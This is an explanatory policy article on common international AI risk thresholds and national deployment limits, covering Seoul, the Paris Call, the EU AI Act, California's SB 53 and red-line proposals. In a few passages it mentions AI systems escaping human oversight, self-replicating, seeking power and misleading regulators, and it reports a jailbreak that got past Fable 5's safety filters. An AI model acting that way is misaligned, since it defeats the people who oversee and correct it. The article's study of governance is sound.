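# Common international targets for AI risk with deployment limits set by each country

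## What a common target and a national limit are

Common targets with national limits are a proposed way to control dangerous AI partly through international agreement and partly through national decisions. Governments would agree on a common target, a level of AI capability or risk that they all use as a reference point. Each government would then set its own national limit, the point at which it bans a model's deployment on its territory or attaches conditions to it. Some writers call this limit a deployment threshold. The design mainly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The two alternatives are a single limit that binds every country and no common target at all. No AI agreement so far fully includes both a common target and national limits, though parts of each exist.

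### One evaluation, two decisions

Suppose two countries, A and B, receive the same evaluation of a model. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Country A lets the developer offer the model to the public, while Country B allows only vetted users, such as security firms and hospital IT departments. The two countries may agree on every number in the evaluation and still decide differently.

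One existing test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test AI models for their governments, ran it together on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The two bodies did not say at what level such a model becomes too dangerous, and gave no advice on its release. Graham and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes how Moonshot soon afterwards released the model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, copy and modify its trained parameters.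 The US government was still debating whether to block or discourage American use of Chinese models of this type. The two governments had therefore measured Kimi K3 together without agreeing on what to do about it.

A shared measurement is an agreement about which tests to run, with what settings, and whose result counts. The settings matter a good deal. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models, they switched off the safeguards to see the most the models could do. A country that tested them with safeguards on would probably get lower scores. Testers also need access to the model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October UK AISI was testing the latest generation again, a British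 minister said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A common target adds a judgement to the measurement. Suppose A and B agree that a model which completes the attack in five attempts out of ten is dangerous enough to call for action everywhere. They have to choose the number five themselves, because no test result can supply it. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the British institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, brought together experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power to discuss such thresholds. According to the OECD's account of the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the underlying question is "how safe is safe enough?", and the participants accepted that any answer depends on values, which a precise-looking probability can hide.

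The national limit is the point at which a government acts on that judgement, or on a stricter one of its own. Country A restricts a model at the target, five completions out of ten. Country B restricts at two because its hospital software is older or its public tolerates less risk. The countries disagree only about models that fall between their limits, such as one that scores three, which B restricts and A does not.

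A country can have several limits for one capability, because the danger depends on the release condition, which is how the developer makes the model available: for internal use only, to vetted customers, as a public service, or as downloadable weights. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they calculate expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. They scale the result down for vetted access and allow it to rise for open weights, because users can copy the weights and remove the safety layers.

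Developers set their own risk thresholds, which are easy to confuse with national limits. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted its model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers at the US government's request, although the company said the model did not cross its own risk threshold (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). The same month the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later the government allowed some "trusted" American organisations to have Mythos 5 (Reuters, in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). In these cases the home state, where the developer is based, set the release conditions for every host state, where people use the model.

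Each country also chooses what happens when a model crosses its limit. If country B responded to a breach only with a letter of complaint, its stricter limit would protect nobody. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU isn't a country, but the Commission's AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models for the whole bloc. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, with some exceptions (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

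### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Targets and limits both need a unit. Three are in use, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how they relate.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk. Regulators can measure compute early and cheaply, but it is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a rougher one for the harm it might cause. Countries could use a compute threshold as a common target to decide which models they all examine. A country could also use one as a limit and ban every model above it, but Koessler and colleagues advise against using compute to decide whether a risky activity goes ahead. *The California Report on Frontier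 AI Policy* (2025) likewise discusses using compute or user-number thresholds to decide which companies a policy covers, and recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric itself when it stops working.

A capability threshold is a test result, such as five completions out of ten, or a described ability that triggers extra safeguards or a decision. Most of the thresholds that AI companies have published are capability thresholds, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) includes pauses in deployment among its examples of what they trigger. Capability thresholds can serve as the common target or as national limits. Countries can agree on a test and a score as the target, and each can attach a release condition to a score of its own. Differences in wording can lead to different limits. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, such as automating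 whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, while Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can cross the OpenAI threshold without yet crossing Google DeepMind's. If one country copied OpenAI's text into law and another copied Google DeepMind's, they would have different limits without intending to.

A risk threshold is a stated amount of harm, combining likelihood and severity, above which a government or company does not accept the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest how such a rule might be worded: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Countries could adopt a risk threshold as a common target, which would fix how much danger they all accept. If a country used one as its national limit, its regulator would refuse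 any release whose estimated risk was too high. A risk threshold is in principle the best of the three units because it refers to what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, modeling the pathways from a capability to the harm, finding the capability at which the risk would become too great, and using that capability as the everyday trigger.

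The indirect route matters for the two-level design because risk depends on the model and also on how many people want to misuse it, how able they are to do so, and how well prepared the surrounding society is. Two countries that accept the same risk can therefore set different capability limits, and both can be right. If the common target is only a capability score, it is harder for outsiders to tell why limits differ. Country B may restrict at a score of two because its hospitals are easy to attack or because its government is more cautious. Even with the same conditions and estimates, governments can differ over how to weigh benefits against harms, how much to count the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty.

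### Four forms of the two-level design

A common target can leave each country a little freedom or a great deal. Four forms cover most of the range, and the network attack can serve as the example for each:

- A floor is a minimum level of protection that every country must meet and may exceed. Every country restricts a model at five completions out of ten, and B may do so at two.
- A band lets each country pick a value between two agreed ends. The agreed range runs from two to five; A picks five, B picks two, and nobody may pick eight.
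- Under guided discretion, a common indicator suggests a value, and the national authority decides and must explain its choice. A score of three points to vetted users only; A's authority allows public release anyway and publishes its reasons.
- A collective goal comes with contributions that each country chooses for itself. Countries agree to hold the world's yearly losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks below a stated sum, and each announces what it will do about it, much as governments do with emissions under the Paris climate agreement.

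The word "floor" can mislead here. More protection means acting at a lower test score, so B, at two, is above the floor.

The forms also differ in what counts as breaking the agreement. Under a floor or a band, a government breaks it by setting a limit outside the permitted range. Guided discretion permits any limit as long as the authority gives its reasons. The collective goal is looser still, because every country can keep its own promise while the promises together fall short of the goal. The floor is probably the best-developed AI proposal of the four. Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as a common minimum floor and a shared measurement procedure, with stricter thresholds allowed. Their definition is meant for companies but applies to countries with little change. It also separates measurement from enforcement. Outsiders could compare and audit the thresholds now, but enforcement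 would have to wait for an oversight body with the power to impose consequences.

EU law has two terms for whether a country may be stricter than the common rule. Under minimum harmonisation, the EU sets a level that national law must reach and may exceed. Member states often find this easier to agree on, because they can keep existing national rules on matters such as consumer protection or the environment. Under maximum harmonisation, national law may not go beyond the common text. Part of the case for it is that it prevents gold-plating, the practice of adding stricter national rules, which critics accuse some governments of using to protect their own firms. However, countries may have to repeal or amend existing laws, as Britain did with parts of its Trade Descriptions Act after an EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Many directives contain both kinds of clause.

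A floor is minimum harmonisation, while a band sets both a minimum and a maximum. Under a minimum rule, country B may restrict the model to vetted users even though country A has opened it to everyone, but under a maximum rule set at five completions, B would have to open it to the public too.

### Three positions and four questions

Advocates of one binding limit usually speak of red lines, which the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) treats as a type of threshold separate from those for compute, capability and risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that are unacceptable everywhere. Participants at a meeting summarised in The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* explored "internationally enforceable thresholds" for dangers ranging from biological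 weapons to AI control of critical infrastructure. A red line can look much like a floor, since most of its advocates would presumably let a country be stricter. But a red line forbids something in every country, while a floor may require only some minimum of protection and let each government decide how much further to go.

The middle position combines the two levels. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, governments took on the task of identifying thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* then proposed standardised international risk thresholds, qualitative at first, with national regulatory bodies putting international safety standards into effect. How far those bodies could depart from the standards is crucial, because if they could not depart at all, the proposal would amount to the single limit.

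The third position lets each country set both its own targets and its own limits. American practice in 2026 comes fairly close to this. ITPro quotes a senior US official who told Politico that American authorities should see new models before foreign partners do because "they're American companies". One anonymous remark about the order of testing is weak evidence of a doctrine, but the same reasoning could easily extend to release.

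None of the positions determines the legal form of an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, discusses risk thresholds and types of agreement separately, and a non-binding declaration can set a strict threshold.

Which position looks best depends on four questions. One is whether anyone can measure AI risk in common terms. If two competent institutes cannot get comparable results, a common target means little and the case for separate national decisions is stronger. A single limit for all countries needs good measurement even more than a common target with national limits does, because a mistake in the single limit would apply everywhere at once.

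A country has a fair claim to choose its own deployment limit if it alone bears the consequences of being lenient. The claim weakens with spillover, meaning harm to countries other than the one that allowed the deployment. For example, once Kimi K3's weights were online, a government that wanted only vetted users to have the model could no longer ensure that by regulating Moonshot's own service.

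People on all sides also cite other fields in which countries have shared targets and kept national limits for decades, but they disagree about how much of that experience applies to AI. The experts at the Paris summit noted that frontier AI changes constantly, serves very many purposes and has little incident data, which makes it hard to set numbers like those used in aviation. Some of them replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

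The last question is whether states would join and then comply. A single strict limit might attract few signatories, perhaps not including the countries where the leading developers are based. Letting each government choose its own limit should attract many more, though some may sign because they would not have to change anything.

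## What governments have agreed and what each sets for itself

Four international texts since 2024 bear directly on a common target for AI risk, but none contains a number. National and regional laws do, but those numbers mostly determine which companies must test, publish and report, and seldom determine whether a model may be released.

### The Seoul promise

Governments came closest to promising a common target in May 2024, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and South Korea, signed it, along with a representative of the EU. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

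The signatories planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They already had two kinds in mind: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They also recognised that each government had to set up a framework for managing these risks in its own jurisdiction.

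Because the Seoul wording allows for mitigation, a model that crossed a threshold could still be released if safeguards reduced the risk enough. The threshold would mark the point where safeguards become necessary, and each government would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

Ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and no joint proposal appears to have followed. The Paris summit's closing statement contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The experts whom the British institute and the OECD gathered there were still discussing how to set thresholds. A new declaration that governments and companies drew up in November 2026 lists the companies' Seoul promises among the earlier work it builds on, but not the ministers' statement.

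Companies made more progress than the governments did. The day before the ministers signed, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds. This is largely why the thresholds in use today come from companies, and why several of the laws described below rely on them.

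### The September 2026 call and the US-China talks

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

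The institution's power to convene governments is modest. Suppose the threshold were five completions out of ten on the simulated network attack, and a new model reached six. The institution would call a meeting, which countries A and B would both attend. Afterwards, A could still let the public use the model while B restricted it. The power to convene is compatible with national limits, and it would give governments a reason to agree on at least one number, because the institution could not call a meeting about a threshold until they had defined it.

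Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The atomic agency has inspectors and binding safeguards agreements with states, whereas the September signatories asked only that states explore creating an institution. Their call isn't binding, and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

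Support has grown since the launch. The first 22 signatures came from leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Senior officials from the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers, met that same week, on 20 September, and pledged further talks on AI safety. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, which reported both the pledge and the planned meeting. By late November the two countries were setting up an AI hotline, according to a headline alongside the Berliner Zeitung's report *„Größter Machttransfer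 in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. A hotline could be useful if a model does something alarming, but neither it nor the promise of more talks commits either government to act once models reach a specified level of capability.

The two can sign the same text, as they did with the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023. The declaration expressed shared concern about frontier models but set no thresholds. Agreeing on a text with consequences seems to be harder.

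### Paris and Bridgetown

The Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, is the closest text so far to the two-level design. President Macron's office, the Élysée, published it on 9 November as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the full text is also in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories commit to a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by technical standards and testing tools. They focus particularly on cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

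At the national level, signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The text does not specify what those standards must contain, so signatories could still apply quite different rules to the same test result. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, similarly stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

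The Paris Call is an agreement to share measurements, with no common target. The shared measurements may also be incomplete. Detailed results on whether a model helps someone make a pathogen are probably sensitive, so a government without its own testing institute might never see the findings that matter most for setting its deployment limit.

Developers also promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They will support independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Policymakers recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses a border.

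The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and that he argued market access should depend on accepting the principles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed at the start. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when the declaration came out.

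The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The complaint is fair, since Macron's office gave no timetable and no sanctions. This weakness matters less for the shared tests, which mainly need money, staff and agreement on methods, than for the promise of strict compliance, which means little in a country whose authorities have set no standards.

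Two weeks later, on 23 November, the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "a common foundation for AI safety", which would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop this framework within a year. In his opening speech he spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), but he did not want every country to follow the same model. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety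 systems.

No government has yet committed to common international targets for AI risk with deployment limits set by each country. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding, and the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

A practical difficulty with national limits, raised at the summit, is that many governments could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. He said many countries also lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere. These countries gain little from the right to choose a limit unless someone else shares test results with them.

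Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, also said, when asked, that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of the sale. The switch is a cruder tool, but a country could use it without agreeing on any test score. It would do little about open-weight models.

### What national rules require

None of these texts binds a developer deciding whether to release a model. The rules below can bind that developer, or at least influence the decision. Although California and New York are states rather than countries, the largest developers have to take their rules into account.

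| Rule and status | Trigger and number | Duty it sets off | Can anyone forbid deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk (applied since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026) | More than 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate models below that | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Yes. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
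| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, published July 2025) | The same models; each company writes its own risk levels and criteria for what is acceptable | Assess four named risks and hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable under those criteria | The company must hold back its own model; the Commission has its powers under the Act |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report at release, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
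| New York, RAISE Act (signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027) | As in California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | No. Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | At least 10^26 operations, a number set by decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and report to the science ministry | In part. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
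| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services (in force since August 2023) | A service for the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people; no compute number | Security assessment and filing with the regulator; at least 90% of sampled outputs must pass | Yes. Regulators can refuse a filing or stop a service |
| United States, federal arrangements of 2026 (mostly voluntary) | Case by case; no published number | Government testing before release, and limited release on request | There is no general licensing law, but the government has used export controls |

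Compute thresholds determine which developers the rules cover. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. No government has shown that harm begins at any of these thresholds, so the gap doesn't reflect a disagreement about danger. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has dangerous capabilities, but the provider can try to rebut this.

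The EU and the two American states largely let the companies covered by their rules decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer describes levels of risk, states which it would accept, and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails its own criteria. In California, a large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks its own framework. A cautious company is therefore held to stricter limits than a less cautious one. The European Commission has some control over this, because the Act obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever criteria they have written. A company can decline the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

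California and New York both considered legal limits on deployment. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing removed it. Both states ended up with disclosure laws. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a deployment limit is much harder to enact than a duty to publish, even within a single state.

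South Korea's minister can order a company to stop breaking the law, which could in practice halt a service. But the order requires a violation, and a developer that had done its risk assessment properly might have a dangerous model without breaking the law. The maximum fine is also low, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

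China has the clearest requirements for models before release. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, a provider samples the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Most of these tests concern content, such as political material, discrimination and infringement of people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into hospital networks. The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company develops and uses internally. Chinese authorities have discussed weapons and loss of control in their AI Safety Governance Framework, but it is guidance without binding thresholds.

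The US federal government has acted more forcefully, though it has less law to rely on. In June 2026 it used an export control order to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was a response to a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that got past Fable 5's safety filters, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic released Fable 5 again on 1 July, after adding filters to block the jailbreak.

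That episode is probably the clearest case so far of a government stopping the deployment of a frontier model because of what the model could do. It also shows how a national limit can work without a threshold, since Anthropic had no public number from which to predict the order or work out how strong the new filters had to be. MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reported that the EU responded to the order with that call.

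### What is common and what is missing

Governments largely agree on which AI risks to worry about. The Seoul statement, the Paris Call, the EU Code and California's law all list loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons. All but the Seoul statement also list cyberattacks. The EU Code adds harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. China's guidance covers many of the same risks. Countries that wanted a common target could adopt this list of risks with few changes. Most of the laws also use training compute to identify the models that need attention, and it would not be hard to draft a single threshold between 10^25 and 10^26.

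Governments have not agreed on a value for risk. California's law comes closest by defining a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies severity but not probability, so two developers could accept very different chances of the same disaster and both consider themselves careful. The definition determines what developers must assess and report, but the law doesn't forbid releasing a model above some level of this risk.

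For example, a model that completes the simulated network attack three times in ten has the same status under every rule in the table as one that completes it eight times in ten, unless a developer's own framework treats them differently. An official in Brussels who wanted to stop the stronger model could use the Commission's powers, but would have to base the case on the developer's criteria or the general duty to reduce systemic risk. An official in Sacramento could check whether the developer had published its framework and followed it.

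## The case for one limit that binds every country

An official who restricts a model in one country cannot stop a developer from releasing a similar one in a country with weaker rules. Advocates of one binding limit therefore want governments to agree on a few things that no AI system may do in any country, and to give up the freedom to permit them at home. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of CeSIA, who argued that countries still divided over how to use AI should at least agree on "what AI must never do".

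### What three proposals would forbid

CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, according to its launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not. The signatories asked governments to reach an agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December.

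The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". A ban on uses binds the people and governments who operate a system. For instance, no government may let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A ban on behaviours binds developers, who may not, for example, build or deploy a system that can replicate itself without human authorisation. Governments would write the prohibitions into national law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could independently check whether systems from any company or country complied. The organisers do not say whose finding would prevail if that body and a national regulator disagreed.

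Scientists from China and the West had drawn up a more definite list 18 months earlier, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of expert meetings. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written in Beijing, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
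- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The burden of proof would fall on developers. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, developers would make their case to their own country's authorities, and an international body could eventually verify how each country applied the rules. Under the Beijing proposal, a country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists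 in Beijing expressed enthusiasm.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they fear that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks would cause human extinction. Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations in every member country. This limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side could refuse. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members.

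The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto over the technical body that adjusts the thresholds. If sanctions failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide cap, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

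The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it, so it has no deployment limit for countries to vary. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by capability, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. If this is right, a national deployment limit comes too late for the worst risks, even if a country sets it very low.

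### The argument from the most permissive country

The main argument for a single limit is that some harms would reach every country and nobody could undo them, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control and copies itself. If the harm is extinction, no government can tighten its limit afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons rest on a similar claim, that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed. The Seoul ministers took a softer view and allowed for safeguards.

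For harms of this kind, the most permissive country largely determines the risk everyone faces. Suppose the models permitted in each of nine countries carry a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and a tenth country accepts a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, people in all ten countries face a yearly risk of about 5.9%. If one of the cautious countries banned its models altogether, the risk would fall only to 5.8%, but if the permissive country adopted the others' standard, it would fall to about 1%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one country is much laxer than the rest.

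Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months.

Companies can also move to wherever the rules are weakest, which gives governments that want to keep them a reason to loosen their own rules. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines call this a "race to the bottom". When each government sets its own limit, a cautious country gives up the benefits of the models it forbids but remains almost as exposed to their risks as before.

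I think this reasoning is sound for harms that are global, though we need evidence to know how many AI harms spread this way. It doesn't require every country to have the same limit, because the trouble comes from countries that are laxer than the rest, and stricter countries could keep their rules. A minimum standard would work just as well as a uniform limit if it prohibited the dangerous act outright. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website that supports red lines, describes them as a "minimum baseline". The argument does count against guided discretion, since country A could still release the model.

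### Whether a single line is easier to check

A single limit is also easier to check. If the limit is five completions out of ten in every country, an inspector needs only the test score. If governments may depart from five when they have good reasons, someone has to judge those reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties often use numbers to prevent disputes over the meaning of words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

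A cap on training compute is also easier to enforce because large training runs need a lot of hardware. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. The draft treaty would require owners to keep any larger cluster in a monitored facility. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, although inspectors might struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100.

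However, a fixed compute cap would soon allow more capable models. Each year, developers need about a third as many operations to reach the same capability, so a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today would need only about 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Officials would have to decide which research the ban covers, and they could disagree about that as they could about any other qualitative rule. A compute cap is easy to verify in its first year or two, but after that it depends on a research ban that is much harder to verify.

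Red lines on behaviour are harder to check from the start. The OECD essay contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with power-seeking, which is harder to define. An AI system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is in some sense increasing its power, and the rule would have to specify whether that counts. The essay also concedes that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given red line. If they bear the burden of proof, a strict regulator would have to keep those models off the market. The essay accepts this consequence and compares it to nuclear power, where an operator must show that a plant is safe before running it.

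Whether Kimi K3 would break a common limit depends heavily on the limit's wording. The model completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. The Beijing scientists wrote that no system should "be able to" carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own, and one success might be enough to show that ability, if the simulation is realistic. The Global Call's organisers suggest prohibiting the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Under their wording, Moonshot could perhaps have offered the model to vetted customers. Before applying the ban, an inspector would also have to decide whether a simulated company network resembles a power grid.

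The Global Call endorses no specific red line, so it does not settle such questions. Its organisers say that scientists and diplomats should define the lines together, and they report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop. There is less agreement on specific limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) presents its red lines as ideas with notable support, and states that participants did not fully agree on them. The Call's vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, but governments would have to define specific lines before they could enforce any.

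### What the least willing state would accept

Suppose B wants the limit at two completions out of ten, A wants five and a third country, C, wants nine. If the treaty needs everyone's consent, C can hold out for nine. B could keep its stricter rule at home, but the common limit would protect nobody from a model that scores eight. The Global Call's organisers present red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. They see this as a strength, because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. It is equally a weakness, because the country that wants the loosest limit can impose it on the whole treaty.

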